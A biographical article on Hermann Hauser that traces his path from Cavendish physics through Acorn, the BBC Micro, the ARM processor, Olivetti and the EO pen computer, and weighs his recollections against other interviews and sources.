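# Hermann Hauser: a biography, from Cavendish physics to Acorn, ARM and Amadeus Capital

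## How did a physicist from the Tyrol come to build the BBC Micro?

Hermann Hauser (born in Vienna on 23 October 1948) is an Austrian physicist, entrepreneur and investor who has made his career in Cambridge, England. In 1978 he and Chris Curry founded Acorn Computers, which made the BBC Micro, the machine on which many British schoolchildren of the 1980s first used a computer. Acorn's engineers went on to design the ARM processor, whose descendants run nearly all smartphones. In 1997 Hauser co-founded Amadeus Capital Partners, a venture capital firm, which buys shares in young companies expecting a few large gains to cover many losses. Most of what is known about his early career comes from interviews that he and his colleagues gave years or decades later, which agree on the outline but often differ on the details.

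### From Wörgl to the Cavendish

Hauser grew up just outside Wörgl, a railway town in the Tyrol, where his father built up a wine wholesale business of about thirty people. In 1964, when Hauser was fifteen, his father came home from Innsbruck with brochures for English language schools and told him to pick one. Hauser told Sharpe in *Dr Hermann Hauser* (2018) that he chose Cambridge over Exeter because the trains were more convenient, and that he had no idea the town had a university. He returned almost every summer, and while studying physics in Vienna, where he specialised in gravitational theory, he began spending the summers as a research assistant at the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department. The results were encouraging, and the laboratory suggested a PhD. His father had wanted an economist for the family firm. An acquaintance who taught physics at Vienna had warned that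 the boy would never be rich, Hauser recalled in *Hermann Hauser interviewed by Alan Macfarlane* (2008).

At the Cavendish, Hauser joined John Field's group, which studied the physics and chemistry of solids. He told Macfarlane that his doctoral work involved firing a laser at a surface to see how plasma formed and whether it set off an explosion, with cameras that took a million pictures a second. The title of his thesis, *Mechanically Activated Chemical Reactions* (1977), does not mention a laser. *Mechanical Properties of Energetic Materials* (1977), a report from the same laboratory that Hauser wrote with Tabor, Field and two others, largely explains the mismatch. Part of the work compared how a reactive solid breaks down under heat, under a laser and under fracture, which is the mechanical trigger. The thesis probably covered more than one of these, and thirty years later Hauser probably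 chose to describe the one that was easiest to picture.

He also came up with what he calls the "Hauser Method", a lazy way, in his words, of getting three reaction parameters out of one experiment. Chemists commonly write the speed of such a reaction as

rate = A × exp(−E/RT) × (1 − α)^n

where α is the fraction of the material that has already reacted, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. That leaves three unknowns: the activation energy E (the barrier the molecules must get over), the frequency factor A, and the order n, which sets how strongly the rate depends on the amount of material left. The Kissinger and Ozawa methods, which Tabor and colleagues used, need several runs at different heating rates. Hauser worked from a single run in a scanning calorimeter, an instrument that warms a sample steadily and records the heat going in or out, and he had a computer draw a graph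 from which he found the order. The natural way to do this is to plot the logarithm of rate/(1 − α)^n against 1/T for different values of n. Only the right n gives a straight line, and the line's slope and intercept then give E and A. Hauser thinks he was one of the first people in Cambridge to bind computer output directly into a thesis.

### A consultancy, a kit and a mail-order business

The computers he had used for this were mainframes, kept in air-conditioned rooms where nobody could touch them without permission. A microprocessor puts a computer's central processing unit, the part that carries out instructions, on a single chip. By the late 1970s an amateur could afford to buy one, wire it to some memory and a keypad, and have a working computer.

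People in Cambridge who were building their own computers met as the Cambridge University Processor Group. Steve Furber, then a doctoral student in aerodynamics, was a member and hoped to build a flight simulator. He told Sharpe in *Professor Dr Steve Furber* (2018) that members ordered chips by post from California on credit cards, and that the "real men" built their processors from separate logic chips while "wimps" like him bought microprocessors. Hauser has said that he joined the group, but Furber remembers him going there to look for staff and taking no active part. That fits Hauser's own description of his talent, which was to recognise the really bright people and talk them into joining.

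Curry knew the electronics trade from working for Clive Sinclair, the Cambridge inventor and manufacturer. He had helped to launch a computer kit called the MK14, which Sinclair was reluctant to develop further. Hauser, by now a research fellow at the Cavendish, knew Curry socially, and the two set up a consultancy, Cambridge Processor Unit Ltd (CPU). Hauser dates it to 1977, but Ingenia's *Dr Hermann Hauser CBE FREng* gives December 1978, with Acorn following as a separate company in March 1979. Furber told Fairbairn in *Oral History of Steve Furber* (2012) that Hauser first approached him in about 1977, so Hauser may be remembering when discussions began.

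CPU's first job was to develop an electronic controller for a Welsh maker of slot machines. Furber wrote much of the software. Sophie Wilson, a Cambridge undergraduate from the Processor Group, designed a circuit to make the machines less likely to pay out when somebody flashed an electronic cigarette lighter near them.

Wilson's next design turned the consultancy into a computer maker, and there are three accounts of how it came about. Hauser told Grossman in *Missing the big time* (1993) that Wilson turned up one day, said she could build a better kit than any on the market, and came back a week later with a hand-wired prototype. Furber says she looked at the MK14 and decided she could do better. Wilson told Goodwin in *Interview with Sophie Wilson* (2007) that Hauser first asked for an electronic pocket diary. She showed him the plans, along with those for an automatic cow feeder and a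 computer she was designing for herself. He asked whether it would all work, she said of course, and he challenged her to build it, which took the summer. Her account is the most specific, and she designed the machine. The result, the Acorn System 1, went on sale in 1979 as a bag of parts for about £80. Hauser likes to say that buyers preferred a kit that did not work, because they then had the satisfaction of fixing it.

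Hauser and Curry put £100 each into Acorn and took no venture capital. Furber's research funding did not allow him to take a second job, so he gave Acorn his designs and Acorn gave him components to play with. Consultancy fees helped to pay for the first computer. Acorn then sold by mail order, a method Curry had learned at Sinclair. It bought full-page advertisements in electronics magazines, readers posted their cheques, and the company had three weeks to send the goods, so it could buy parts with money its customers had already paid. In March 1980 it launched the Atom, a computer in a proper case at about £120. Hauser told Grossman that after the launch "we just couldn't shovel the cheques to the bank". When cash ran short, a local bank manager provided an overdraft of £5,000 and later £10,000.

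### The BBC contract

In early 1980 the BBC's education staff began planning a television series to teach the public about computers, which grew into the Computer Literacy Project. Sheila Innes, later the corporation's controller of educational broadcasting, told the BBC (2018) that worries about job losses and British competitiveness prompted the project. The BBC wanted a machine that viewers could buy and use alongside the programmes. Under some government pressure to buy British, it chose the NewBrain, from the state-owned firm Newbury Laboratories.

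Newbury could not get the machine ready. Hauser usually says the BBC had worked with the firm for two years without seeing a prototype, but that must be too long, since Acorn had the contract by about Easter 1981. The BBC then invited other companies to bid. Hauser has spoken of six, and when Sharpe asked him about it, he named Sinclair, Tangerine, Dragon, Orange, NewBrain and Nascom, and said he thought he had it "roughly right". According to Hauser, Sinclair told the BBC to look no further than a Sinclair.

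Acorn's candidate was the Proton, its planned successor to the Atom. The main factual dispute about that week is how much of the Proton existed. Hauser says that Furber had a design "in his drawer" with most of the features the BBC wanted. Furber told Sharpe that they "hadn't even got a design", only a sketch of a machine with two processors and a preliminary circuit diagram. Wilson agrees that there was no prototype. Acorn had less of a design than Hauser remembers, but its engineers had already tested the hard ideas. The year before, Furber had built a computer at home in which the processor and the display took turns using the same memory. He told Fairbairn that he took this principle directly into the BBC Micro and ran it at twice the speed. Wilson had software from earlier Acorn machines that used the same microprocessor, the 6502.

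Nobody disputes that Hauser got Furber and Wilson to try by falsely telling one of them that the other thought it could be done, a trick Furber calls "chicanery", but he and Furber remember the order of the calls differently. In Hauser's version, the BBC's people came on a Monday, set out a specification that he thought was way over the top, and said they would be back on Friday. He rang Furber, who said a prototype by then was out of the question. He then rang Wilson and said that Furber thought they might manage it if they really tried. Wilson said it was impossible, but if Furber was in, so was she. In Furber's version, Hauser rang Wilson first, at the weekend, and she said no. He then told Furber that Wilson thought it could be done, Furber said that in that case he would have a go, and Hauser phoned Wilson back. The order hardly matters, except that the disagreement is a reason to be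 careful about trusting anyone's memory of the rest.

Furber filled in the circuit diagram. Hauser borrowed a man from the university's Computer Laboratory, Ramesh Bannerji (Grossman's spelling), who could wire a board by hand as fast as somebody read out the connections. Debugging went on for days and nights, during which Hauser, by his own account, mostly made tea. At eight on Friday morning, with the visitors due at ten, the prototype still did not work. It was connected by cable to a development system, and Hauser suggested that the clock wire in the cable was delaying the timing signal, putting the two machines slightly out of step. They cut the cable and the prototype ran on its own. Hauser told this story in 1993, so he did not get it from the television drama *Micro Men* (2009), which includes the scene. Furber told Fairbairn that he and Wilson debugged the machine together and that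 it started working at about seven. Both accounts can be true if the machine was still connected to the development system at seven and ran alone after they cut the cable an hour or so later.

When the BBC's people arrived, they saw a prototype running code and a mock-up of the case by the industrial designer Allen Boothroyd. Furber and Hauser both think the speed of the work impressed the visitors. Wilson's explanation is that the machine Acorn was building anyway was close to what the BBC wanted. The BBC still asked for teletext, a system for sending pages of text with television signals, so that viewers could download programs from a broadcast. It also insisted on line numbers in BBC BASIC, the programming language that Wilson wrote for the machine.

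### Sales and schools

Acorn released the BBC Micro on 1 December 1981. The Model A, with 16 kilobytes of memory, initially cost £235, and the Model B, with 32 kilobytes, cost £335. The prices soon rose to £299 and £399. The BBC had expected to sell 12,000 machines. Furber and Wilson travelled to give talks explaining the computer, the first of them in a London lecture theatre with seven or eight hundred seats. About three times as many people came as the hall could hold, some of them in coaches from Birmingham.

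Hauser and Furber both put eventual sales at about 1.5 million, which may be too high. Acorn had sold half a million by 1986, according to the Science Museum's *Celebrating Sophie Wilson and 40 years of the ARM microprocessor*, and the model that replaced it that year sold only about 200,000 by 1989. The Centre for Computing History's *Sophie Wilson* gives a more cautious figure of "more than one million". Even half a million is about forty times the forecast.

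Schools were a large part of the demand. The government paid half the price of a computer for any school that chose one of three British models, including the BBC Micro. The Science Museum reports that 92 per cent of British secondary schools used it. Many linked their machines with Econet, Acorn's local network, which let a roomful of computers share files from one disc drive when drives were expensive. Hauser told Macfarlane that he and his colleagues sketched Econet one evening on a napkin in a restaurant near the office, and that Andy Hopper, a computer scientist at the university who became an Acorn director, said it would never work and redesigned it. Hauser also claims there were 10,000 Econets in British schools in 1980 and 1981. The BBC Micro only went on sale in December 1981, so either the date is too early or he was counting something other than networks.

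Acorn needed more than a £10,000 overdraft to build machines on this scale. Hauser asked his bank manager for a million pounds, far more than the manager had authority to lend, and Barclays took the account instead. Matthew Bullock, a young banker there who had been following Cambridge's new technology firms, saw that customers had already paid about £2 million into an escrow account, which holds buyers' money until the seller delivers. These payments proved the demand, so the bank's only risk was that Acorn might fail to make the computers. By Hauser's figures, turnover rose from £8 million to £40 million in one year.

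Success also made Acorn indifferent to what other manufacturers were doing. Hauser says that Bill Gates came to Cambridge to sell him Microsoft's operating system, MS-DOS, and that he turned it down because it was a step backwards from Acorn's own. He may have been right about the engineering, but the IBM PC became the industry standard. In 2001 he told Woolley in *Yes, I could have been Bill Gates* that his biggest mistake had been to hog the rights to the BBC Micro when Acorn could have used it to set a standard itself.

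### Did £200 grow a million-fold?

Hauser often says that every pound he and Curry invested in Acorn became a million. He told Macfarlane that they invested £200 in all and that the company went public at £200 million. But when Acorn floated, the two no longer owned the whole company, and the market did not value it at £200 million.

Acorn floated on the Unlisted Securities Market, London's market for smaller companies, in the autumn of 1983 (Hauser has sometimes said 1984). The minimum price of 120p a share valued the company at about £135 million. Hauser's holding was worth £64 million and Curry's £51 million. Together that was £115 million, or 575,000 times their £200.

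Acorn's value reached £216 million in 1984. The founders still held 85.7 per cent at the start of 1985. If they held the same share when Acorn was worth £216 million, their stake was worth about £185 million, a gain of about 925,000 times. Hauser's remark to Grossman that "at one stage" each pound was worth a million is therefore nearly right. The version about the flotation overstates the gain by about three quarters.

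Sources disagree about the starting stake. Ingenia reports that the founders paid £50 each, which would double all these multiples and make the flotation claim true. But the passage seems to describe the cost of registering a company, and Hauser gave the £200 figure in two interviews fifteen years apart, so £100 each is better supported. Most of the gain was on paper either way. The flotation put only a tenth of the shares on the market, and the roughly £13.4 million it raised went mainly towards subsidiaries in the United States and West Germany.

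### The crash of 1984 and the sale to Olivetti

For five years Acorn's one persistent problem had been making enough computers. In August 1983 it launched the Electron, a cut-down BBC Micro priced at just under £200 to compete with Sinclair's cheap ZX Spectrum. The Electron combined most of the BBC Micro's circuitry in a single custom chip, and the supplier could not produce enough chips. Acorn missed most of the Christmas trade, and parents bought other machines. So for 1984 Acorn signed contracts for much larger volumes, with little freedom to cut them.

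Then demand fell. The Register's *ARM creators Sophie Wilson and Steve Furber* (2012) describes resellers who had ordered Electrons in the hundreds of thousands, and units stacking up in the warehouse as the market collapsed. Wilson told Goodwin about a "Christmas that wasn't", when families spent their spare money on other things, especially CD players. She thinks the Electron should have come out a year earlier. Hauser remembers computers finally arriving by the lorry load just when nobody wanted them, at a company that had never had to cut off supply.

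He told Grossman that Acorn had commitments for some 250,000 unwanted machines. When Acorn was rescued, its unsold stock was about 100,000 Electrons and 40,000 BBC Micros, so his figure probably includes computers still on order. He blames the disaster on the market, which did sink or nearly sink several of Acorn's competitors, but Acorn's own spending had also left it vulnerable. It reportedly spent £10 million on an American operation that won almost no customers, partly because the BBC Micro's many sockets made it very hard to meet American limits on radio interference. It was also paying for a business computer that mostly never reached the shops and for the early work on ARM.

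By February 1985 Acorn owed £31.1 million, and one creditor had petitioned a court to wind it up. On 20 February Hauser and Curry signed an agreement with Olivetti, the Italian maker of office machines and computers, which paid £10.39 million for 49.3 per cent of the company. At that price Acorn was worth about £21 million, a tenth of its value the year before. The founders' share dropped to 36.5 per cent, worth about £7.7 million.

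The money did not last, since Acorn had lost £10.9 million in the previous six months. In July Olivetti put in another £4 million and raised its holding to 79.8 per cent. The main creditors wrote off £7.9 million, the BBC gave up half the royalties Acorn owed it, and Hauser and Curry were left with less than 15 per cent between them. When Hauser says that Olivetti bought 80 per cent of Acorn, he is combining the two deals.

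The workforce shrank from a peak of 480 to about 270. Wilson told Goodwin that Hauser had kept most of the trouble away from the staff, which made the redundancies harder to understand. Hauser went to Olivetti as vice president for research. Wilson and Furber stayed at Acorn, and Wilson says the processor project there was never in danger.

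## Where did the ARM processor come from, and what was Hauser's part in it?

The processor project that survived Acorn's collapse began in 1983, when the company was still selling every BBC Micro it could make. The BBC Micro's 6502 was an 8-bit microprocessor, which handles data one byte (eight binary digits) at a time. Acorn's engineers wanted at least a 16-bit chip for the next machine and expected to buy one. They tried the Motorola 68000, the Intel 80286 and the National Semiconductor 32016, but all three disappointed them.

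### What was wrong with the chips on sale

Furber gave Fairbairn two reasons. The new processors were slower than the 6502 to respond to interrupts, the signals a keyboard, disc drive or network sends when it needs the processor. They also could not read data as fast as ordinary memory chips could deliver it, which wasted some of the speed of what was then the most expensive part of a small computer.

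Wilson did the sum in the Computer History Museum's *Wilson, Sophie oral history* (2012). A 6502 running at 4 megahertz reads one byte in every clock cycle, or 4 million bytes a second. A 68000 at 8 megahertz reads two bytes at a time, but each read takes four cycles:

8 million cycles ÷ 4 cycles per read × 2 bytes = 4 million bytes a second

So a newer chip with twice the clock speed and twice the width could read data from memory no faster than the old one. Acorn knew how to build memory systems that could supply 16 to 32 million bytes a second, but nobody sold a processor that could use data that fast.

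### Did Intel's refusal lead to ARM?

Hauser's own account is more dramatic. He told Sharpe that he went to Intel and said its processor would do, except that Intel had "screwed up the pinout" by sending addresses and data through the same pins. He asked to buy the die, the bare piece of silicon, so that Acorn could package it with the pins it wanted. He says Intel flatly refused, and that if it had agreed, "the ARM would not exist". Archives of IT repeats this as fact, but only in its summary of the same interview.

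Nobody else gives Intel this role. Wilson and Furber both say Acorn developed ARM because all the available chips fell short, and Wilson remembers that Acorn did build the 80286 into a machine, which Hauser planned to sell to businesses. In 1993 Hauser himself told Grossman that ARM came from a policy of designing computers in silicon instead of assembling them from other companies' parts. There is also a technical problem with Hauser's story, in which he first named the chip as the 8086 and then corrected himself to the "8286", presumably meaning the 80286. The 80286 has separate pins for addresses and data, while the older 8086 used the same pins for both.

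Hauser may well have asked Intel for a die and been refused. But his engineers would probably have kept looking even if Intel had agreed, because new pins would not have made the processor respond to interrupts any faster.

### Doing less with each instruction

The alternative was RISC, short for reduced instruction set computer. Suppose a program has to add 5 to a number in memory. On a conventional processor of the time, a single instruction could fetch the number, add 5 and put the result back. A RISC processor needs three separate instructions to load the number, add 5 and store the result. But simple instructions need less circuitry, and most take the same short time, which makes them easy to overlap.

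The first ARM processed instructions in three overlapping stages. While it carried out one instruction, it decoded the next and fetched the one after that. If every stage takes one clock cycle, 100 instructions take 102 cycles instead of 300. A complicated instruction that runs for many cycles delays every instruction behind it.

This dealt well with both of Acorn's complaints. Because the processor had no long instructions, Furber could work out the longest time it would take to respond to an interrupt. For memory, the team went straight from 8 bits to 32, since a 32-bit chip reads twice as much at a time as a 16-bit one. Memory chips store data in rows and can read along an open row faster than they can open a new one, and the team used this too. Programs mostly run through memory in order, so the ARM sends a signal whenever its next address follows on from the last. Furber told Fairbairn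 that this needed about half a dozen logic gates and one pin, and gave 50 per cent more bandwidth (data read per second). He thought it too obvious to patent, which he now suspects was a mistake.

The idea of RISC came from IBM, and by the early 1980s David Patterson's group at Berkeley and John Hennessy's at Stanford had built RISC processors. Furber remembers Hauser bringing in their papers. Wilson says that Andy Hopper, the Cambridge computer scientist who had redesigned Econet, put the first papers on her desk, and Hauser also credits Hopper with spotting them. Hopper probably found the papers and Hauser passed at least some of them on. Furber was encouraged that the universities had made reasonably competitive processors with a class of graduate students in about a year.

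### Two designers, or eight?

Wilson began sketching instruction sets, but neither she nor Furber thought Acorn was likely to build a processor. They had visited National Semiconductor's design centre in Israel and seen a huge building full of engineers. In October 1983 they flew to Phoenix, Arizona, to see the Western Design Center, which was working on a successor to the 6502. They found a small team designing the chip in a suburban bungalow, with local school pupils helping in their summer holidays. On the way home, Furber told Wilson that if these people could design a microprocessor, maybe Acorn could too. Bill Mensch, who ran the Phoenix firm, told The Register that they left upset because he would not start on a 32-bit chip straight away. Wilson agrees that his new processor was not what they wanted, but she remembers leaving "utterly convinced that designing processors was simple".

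Wilson designed the instruction set, the list of operations a programmer can tell the processor to perform. She had written Acorn's BASIC interpreters and knew what a language needed from a chip. Furber designed the microarchitecture, the arrangement of circuits that carries out the instructions. He wrote a working model of the processor in BBC BASIC, and the whole development program was only about 850 lines long. He then described each block of the chip in two or three pages, and Acorn's chip designers turned these descriptions into circuits and a physical layout.

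Acorn had hired these designers, and bought design software from the American chip maker VLSI Technology, before it had any chip for them to work on. This was probably Hauser's most useful decision. He also made ARM an official project and backed it because he trusted Wilson and Furber. Wilson calls him an integral part of the work, though he provided none of the technology. She and Furber would talk to him, usually on the walk to the pub at lunchtime, and then go back and revise the design.

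The team that designed the first ARM was tiny by the industry's standards, and this forced it to keep the chip simple. Hauser likes to say that he gave the team no people and no money, two advantages that Intel and Motorola never gave theirs. He told Sharpe that ARM is the only microprocessor in the world designed by just two people, but Furber counts three chip designers who worked directly on the first ARM, and Wilson remembers four. Furber also told The Register that the job took 10 or 12 person-years over 18 months, which works out at seven or eight people full time. Acorn had plenty of money when the project started, in the year of its flotation, and ran short only towards the end of the design.

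### The chip that ran without power

In January 1985 Furber went to VLSI Technology's office in Munich for the final checks. The finished chips reached Cambridge on the morning of 26 April. The engineers fixed some faults on the test board, and by the afternoon the processor was running BBC BASIC.

Olivetti had bought 49 per cent of Acorn two months earlier without knowing that the project existed. According to the Archives of IT (2018) summary of an interview with Furber, Acorn's staff were not allowed to mention ARM during the negotiations, and Olivetti had no idea what to make of it afterwards. Hauser told Grossman that Olivetti bought Acorn specifically for its technology, but that could not have included ARM if Olivetti did not know about it.

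When Furber tried to measure how much current the new chip drew, the meter read zero. The board had a fault, and no current was reaching the power pins. A signal pin at high voltage can leak a little current into a chip's internal supply, and the ARM needed so little that it was running on the leakage.

Wilson calls the low power consumption "a complete accident". Furber gives a more qualified account. He explains that Acorn wanted to put the processor in a plastic package, because ceramic ones cost much more, but plastic could cope with only about one watt of heat. The design software gave rough estimates of power, so the team left a very wide margin, and the processor ended up using less than a tenth of a watt. For a desktop computer, the benefit was a cheaper package. Low power became the main reason to choose an ARM only later, when companies wanted to build computers that ran on batteries.

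### Hauser's figures

Hauser has said for decades that the first ARM was 20 times as fast as the Z80, the 8-bit processor in Sinclair's computers, even though both had 30,000 transistors. In 1993 he said that the 6502 also had 30,000.

The Register reports that the first ARM had 25,000 transistors, so Hauser is roughly right about that chip. But the usual count for the Z80 is about 8,500, and for the 6502 about 3,500, so the ARM had roughly three times as many transistors as the Z80 and seven times as many as the 6502. Hauser may be thinking of Intel's 8086, which had about 29,000. The chips Acorn turned down would have supported his point better, as the 68000 had about 68,000 transistors and the 80286 about 134,000.

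The speed claim is more believable. An ARM running at 8 megahertz and reading four bytes per cycle could take in up to 32 million bytes a second, 16 times the 2 million of the 6502 in a BBC Micro. Wilson thought memory bandwidth predicted the speed of processors like these, though the actual difference in speed would have depended on the program.

He also told Grossman, wrongly, that ARM was the world's first RISC processor. IBM, Berkeley and Stanford had all built one earlier. Furber says only that he was surprised in April 1985 that no large company had yet released a commercial one.

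### The spin-out of 1990

Acorn needed three more chips, to manage memory, video, and input and output, before it could sell a computer based on ARM. That computer, the Archimedes, came out in 1987 at just under £900. It was very fast for the price, but Acorn now sold mainly to British schools, whose computer budget the government set each year. Acorn's income stayed flat while the cost of keeping the processor competitive rose.

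Furber spent part of his last two years at Acorn drawing up plans for a separate ARM company, but he could not find a way to make it profitable. The company would license out the design and earn a royalty on every chip sold. The royalty would be small, because the ARM took up only a small part of a chip, and it would arrive only after the customer had designed, made and sold a product. At a hypothetical royalty of 5p a chip, a company that spent £1 million a year would break even only if its customers sold 20 million chips a year. Furber gave up and left in August 1990 for a professorship at Manchester, a couple of months before Apple got in touch.

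Apple was developing the Newton, a handheld computer that users wrote on with a pen. When Larry Tesler took over the project, the design was built around AT&T's Hobbit processor. Hauser says Tesler was afraid AT&T would drop the Hobbit, as it had already dropped another microprocessor, whereas a small Cambridge company that depended on the ARM would never abandon it.

Tesler gave other reasons in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Larry Tesler, part 3 of 3* (2017). The design he inherited already used an ARM to control peripherals, alongside one or two Hobbits. He proposed making the ARM the only processor to reduce the cost. The Hobbits that AT&T delivered were also very buggy, which he called "one reason" for dropping them. Symmetrical Data Security (2022) adds that the Hobbit was slow, but Tesler and Hauser both remember the two chips performing about equally.

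Tesler may have had Hauser's reason in mind too. But the little company did not exist when Apple started looking at the chip, so that argument can only have helped once a spin-out was under discussion. Apple wanted a spin-out because it was uncomfortable relying on Acorn, a competitor, for its processor. Acorn had for a couple of years wanted to be rid of the cost of ARM, and the deal took only a couple of months.

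Advanced RISC Machines Ltd started work in November 1990 in an old barn at Swaffham Bulbeck, a village outside Cambridge. Acorn contributed the design and twelve engineers, including Jamie Urquhart, who had led the chip designers, and Tudor Brown and Mike Muller, who had led the work on two of the Archimedes's other chips. Acorn's partners were Apple, which reportedly put in $1.5 million for 43 per cent, and VLSI Technology, which had manufactured the ARM from the start. Acorn held 46 per cent in 1993, which would leave about 11 per cent for VLSI and any other shareholders if Apple's share had not changed. Wilson stayed at Acorn and consulted for the new firm.

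Dave Jaggar, who joined ARM in 1991 and became head of architecture design, writes in the abstract of his talk *The ARM Architecture* that Apple's money was enough for 18 months and that the processor was "practically extinct". Robin Saxby, whom the partners brought in to run the company, found the business model that Furber had missed. ARM would license its design rather than make chips, and would charge each chip maker a large fee up front and royalties later. The fees paid the wages while the royalties built up, and each new licensee had a reason to sell ARM chips.

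### Was Hauser a co-founder of ARM?

Hauser co-founded Acorn, the company that created the ARM processor, and he set up and protected the project. People often call him a co-founder of ARM as well, which is accurate only if "ARM" means the processor project. Sharpe introduced him as known for spinning ARM out, but he had moved to Olivetti long before the spin-out, and by 1990 he was running the Active Book Company, which was developing its own pen computer. The founding shareholders of ARM Ltd were three companies, and Hauser was neither one of the twelve engineers nor the chief executive. He did meet Tesler around this time and may have helped persuade him. Furber, who had left Acorn by then but kept in touch with friends there, describes Apple approaching Acorn and does not mention Hauser.

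Hauser's new company was also a customer. Furber's last hands-on ARM design was a version for the Active Book whose clock could stop, to save battery power, without the chip losing its contents. The chip was never used in a product. AT&T invested in the business that absorbed Hauser's company and wanted it to use AT&T's own processor, the Hobbit. Hauser ended up using it, while Apple used the ARM.

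### Did ARM save Apple?

Hauser told Sharpe that Apple sold its $1.5 million stake for $800 million when it was in deep financial trouble. According to Hauser, John Sculley, Apple's chief executive at the time of the spin-out, has said publicly that the company would not have survived without the sale.

The purchase price may be too low. It is often given as £1.5 million, which was nearly $3 million in 1990, so somebody may have miscopied it as $1.5 million. Proceeds of about $800 million are plausible, but only as the total of Apple's sales over several years.

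Apple began selling its ARM shares only after its financial crisis had passed. It lost nearly $1.9 billion in its 1996 and 1997 financial years. Microsoft invested $150 million in August 1997, and Apple was back in profit by the end of that year. ARM did not float on the stock market until April 1998, and Apple sold its shares from then on, which improved its results for several years. Sculley had left in 1993, before both the crisis and the sales.

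### From the Newton to the phone

The Newton went on sale in 1993 and flopped. By then chip makers were learning to put a whole system on one chip, and mobile phones were the fastest-growing use for such chips. The ARM left plenty of room on the chip for a phone's other circuits and used little battery power, and any manufacturer could license it.

ARM's 32-bit instructions took up a lot of memory, which phone makers wanted to save. In the mid-1990s Jaggar and his colleagues added Thumb, a set of 16-bit versions of the most common instructions, which made programs about a third smaller. Texas Instruments built the design into chips for Nokia, whose 1997 phone, the 6110, sold in very large numbers. Hauser credits Nokia with making ARM the standard in mobile phones, and in 2018 he put its share of that market at 95 per cent. Furber told Fairbairn in early 2012 that manufacturers had shipped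 over 30 billion ARM processors in total. By Hauser's figure, they sold 20 billion in 2017 alone.

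## What did Hauser build and back after Acorn?

After Olivetti rescued Acorn in 1985, Hauser became Olivetti's vice-president of research and moved to Ivrea, its home town in north-west Italy. By his account, Olivetti sold more personal computers than any other European firm, but it had started as a typewriter maker and did little research of its own. He told Sharpe that he set up seven laboratories, four in Italy and one each in Cambridge, Nuremberg and Silicon Valley. Tebbutt (1990) gives the number as eight in *Let's hope General Magic learns from ABC*.

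Andy Hopper ran the Cambridge laboratory, which Hauser considers by far the most successful, while keeping his university post. One recruit was Maurice Wilkes, who had led the building of EDSAC, one of the first modern computers, in the 1940s and was now in his seventies. Hauser brought him a contract and offered to change anything he disliked. Wilkes replied that Hauser was a young man in a hurry and that he himself was an old one, and signed it. The laboratory's engineers developed the Active Badge, which let a building's computers track its wearer, and VNC, a program for operating one computer from the screen of another. When Olivetti ran into trouble in the 1990s, the laboratory found other sponsors and started turning its projects into companies. Olivetti eventually sold it to the American telephone company AT&T, which closed it in 2002. VNC and most of the companies came years after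 Hauser had left, so Hopper and his staff deserve most of the credit for them.

Hauser says Elserino Piol, Olivetti's vice-chairman, was his first boss. Piol also ran an investment arm that bought stakes in young American companies, and Hauser travelled with him and worked on the deals. He told Macfarlane that this was "an apprenticeship for becoming a venture capitalist".

### The Active Book

Hauser left Olivetti in 1988 and started the Active Book Company in Cambridge. The company planned to make an A4-sized computer with a pen instead of a keyboard, an idea he had had since the early days of Acorn. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Active Book Prototype Circuit Boards*, he invested £1 million of his own money, and Olivetti bought 7 per cent of the company, bringing the total funding to $5 million. He demonstrated the machine to as many large companies as he could, because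 he thought Acorn had gone wrong by keeping its technology to itself.

Tebbutt expected the Active Book in early 1991 at about £1,200. It was meant for managers who did not type. They would write appointments in an on-screen diary, add written or spoken comments to a report, and link any item to any other, such as a fax to the meeting it concerned. Computers of the time were bad at recognising handwriting, so the Active Book mostly kept it as written, although it could also turn neat writing into text.

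The machine needed far more than $5 million to develop, and Hauser found the money in America. Kleiner Perkins, a Californian venture capital firm, had backed GO, which wrote PenPoint, an operating system for pen computers. GO decided to give up hardware, and in July 1991 Kleiner Perkins formed EO with ten of GO's hardware designers. Slater and Gwennap report in *EO 440 Personal Communicator* that EO acquired Active Book and that Hauser became EO's chief technical officer. Hauser's own machine did not survive the merger, and Buxton describes it in *Active Book Prototype* as a "(kind of) working prototype" that never reached the market.

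AT&T was EO's most important backer, but it nearly didn't invest. It was buying the computer maker NCR for about $7 billion, and Hauser told Sharpe that this would have given AT&T a second pen computing business alongside EO. Only AT&T's board could decide whether to pay for both. Hauser took his slides to New Jersey, presented them to the chairman and three other directors, and got the money.

EO announced two machines in November 1992. Hauser recalls that at the launch in Las Vegas, somebody sketched a map on the screen and sent it over the mobile network to a person in the audience. He says AT&T was so afraid of a failure that it shut down the city's network and reprogrammed it to carry one call, which was possible because perhaps ten or twenty people there had mobile phones. That number cannot be right, since Americans already had 8 million cellular phones, according to Slater and Gwennap.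 AT&T also did not own a mobile network in 1992, but it made equipment for mobile networks, so it may have persuaded a local operator to keep a channel free.

### Why the pen computer failed

EO hoped that devices like its own would have more than 100 million users by the end of the decade. Pen-Based Computing's *High-flyer EO is GOne!* (1994) puts EO's sales at under 10,000. AT&T raised its stake to 52 per cent in August 1993, and EO cut its staff by half the following February. By then it had switched to developing a smaller device with a built-in cellular phone. AT&T, which had spent an estimated $50 million, looked for other investors to share the cost and found none. The remaining 97 employees learned of the closure on 26 July 1994, and EO closed three days later.

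Hauser's explanation is that EO built an iPad too early, before the screens and software were good enough. Pen-Based Computing argues instead that EO should have sold to hospitals and insurance companies, which had forms to fill in away from a desk, but that the company's investors wanted a mass market that did not yet exist. Price must also have mattered. An EO with a modem and a cellular phone cost $3,298, and Slater and Gwennap thought consumers would need a price nearer $500.

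But price alone does not explain it, because Apple's Newton cost about $700 and flopped too. The pen computer that succeeded was the PalmPilot of 1996, which cost about $300 and did little more than keep a diary, an address book and notes synced with the owner's desktop computer. EO's machines were meant to replace the computer, the fax and the telephone all at once. Tebbutt, who had found the Active Book almost irresistible in 1990, told Bowen (1995), in *Micro man with a macro plan*, that the idea was spot-on but the product was "a dog", and that Hauser "wants the future here more quickly than it wants to arrive."

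### Virata, NetChannel and the angel years

By 1995 Hauser had invested his own money in 20 companies, Bowen reports. Such investors are called business angels, and Hauser has often said that he supplied about half the angel money in Cambridge. Nobody kept a count that could confirm this, but other angels were certainly scarce. The companies included Cambridge Display Technology, which was developing light-emitting plastics for thin screens, and Electronic Share Information, which published share prices on the internet until the London Stock Exchange cut off its supply in September 1995.

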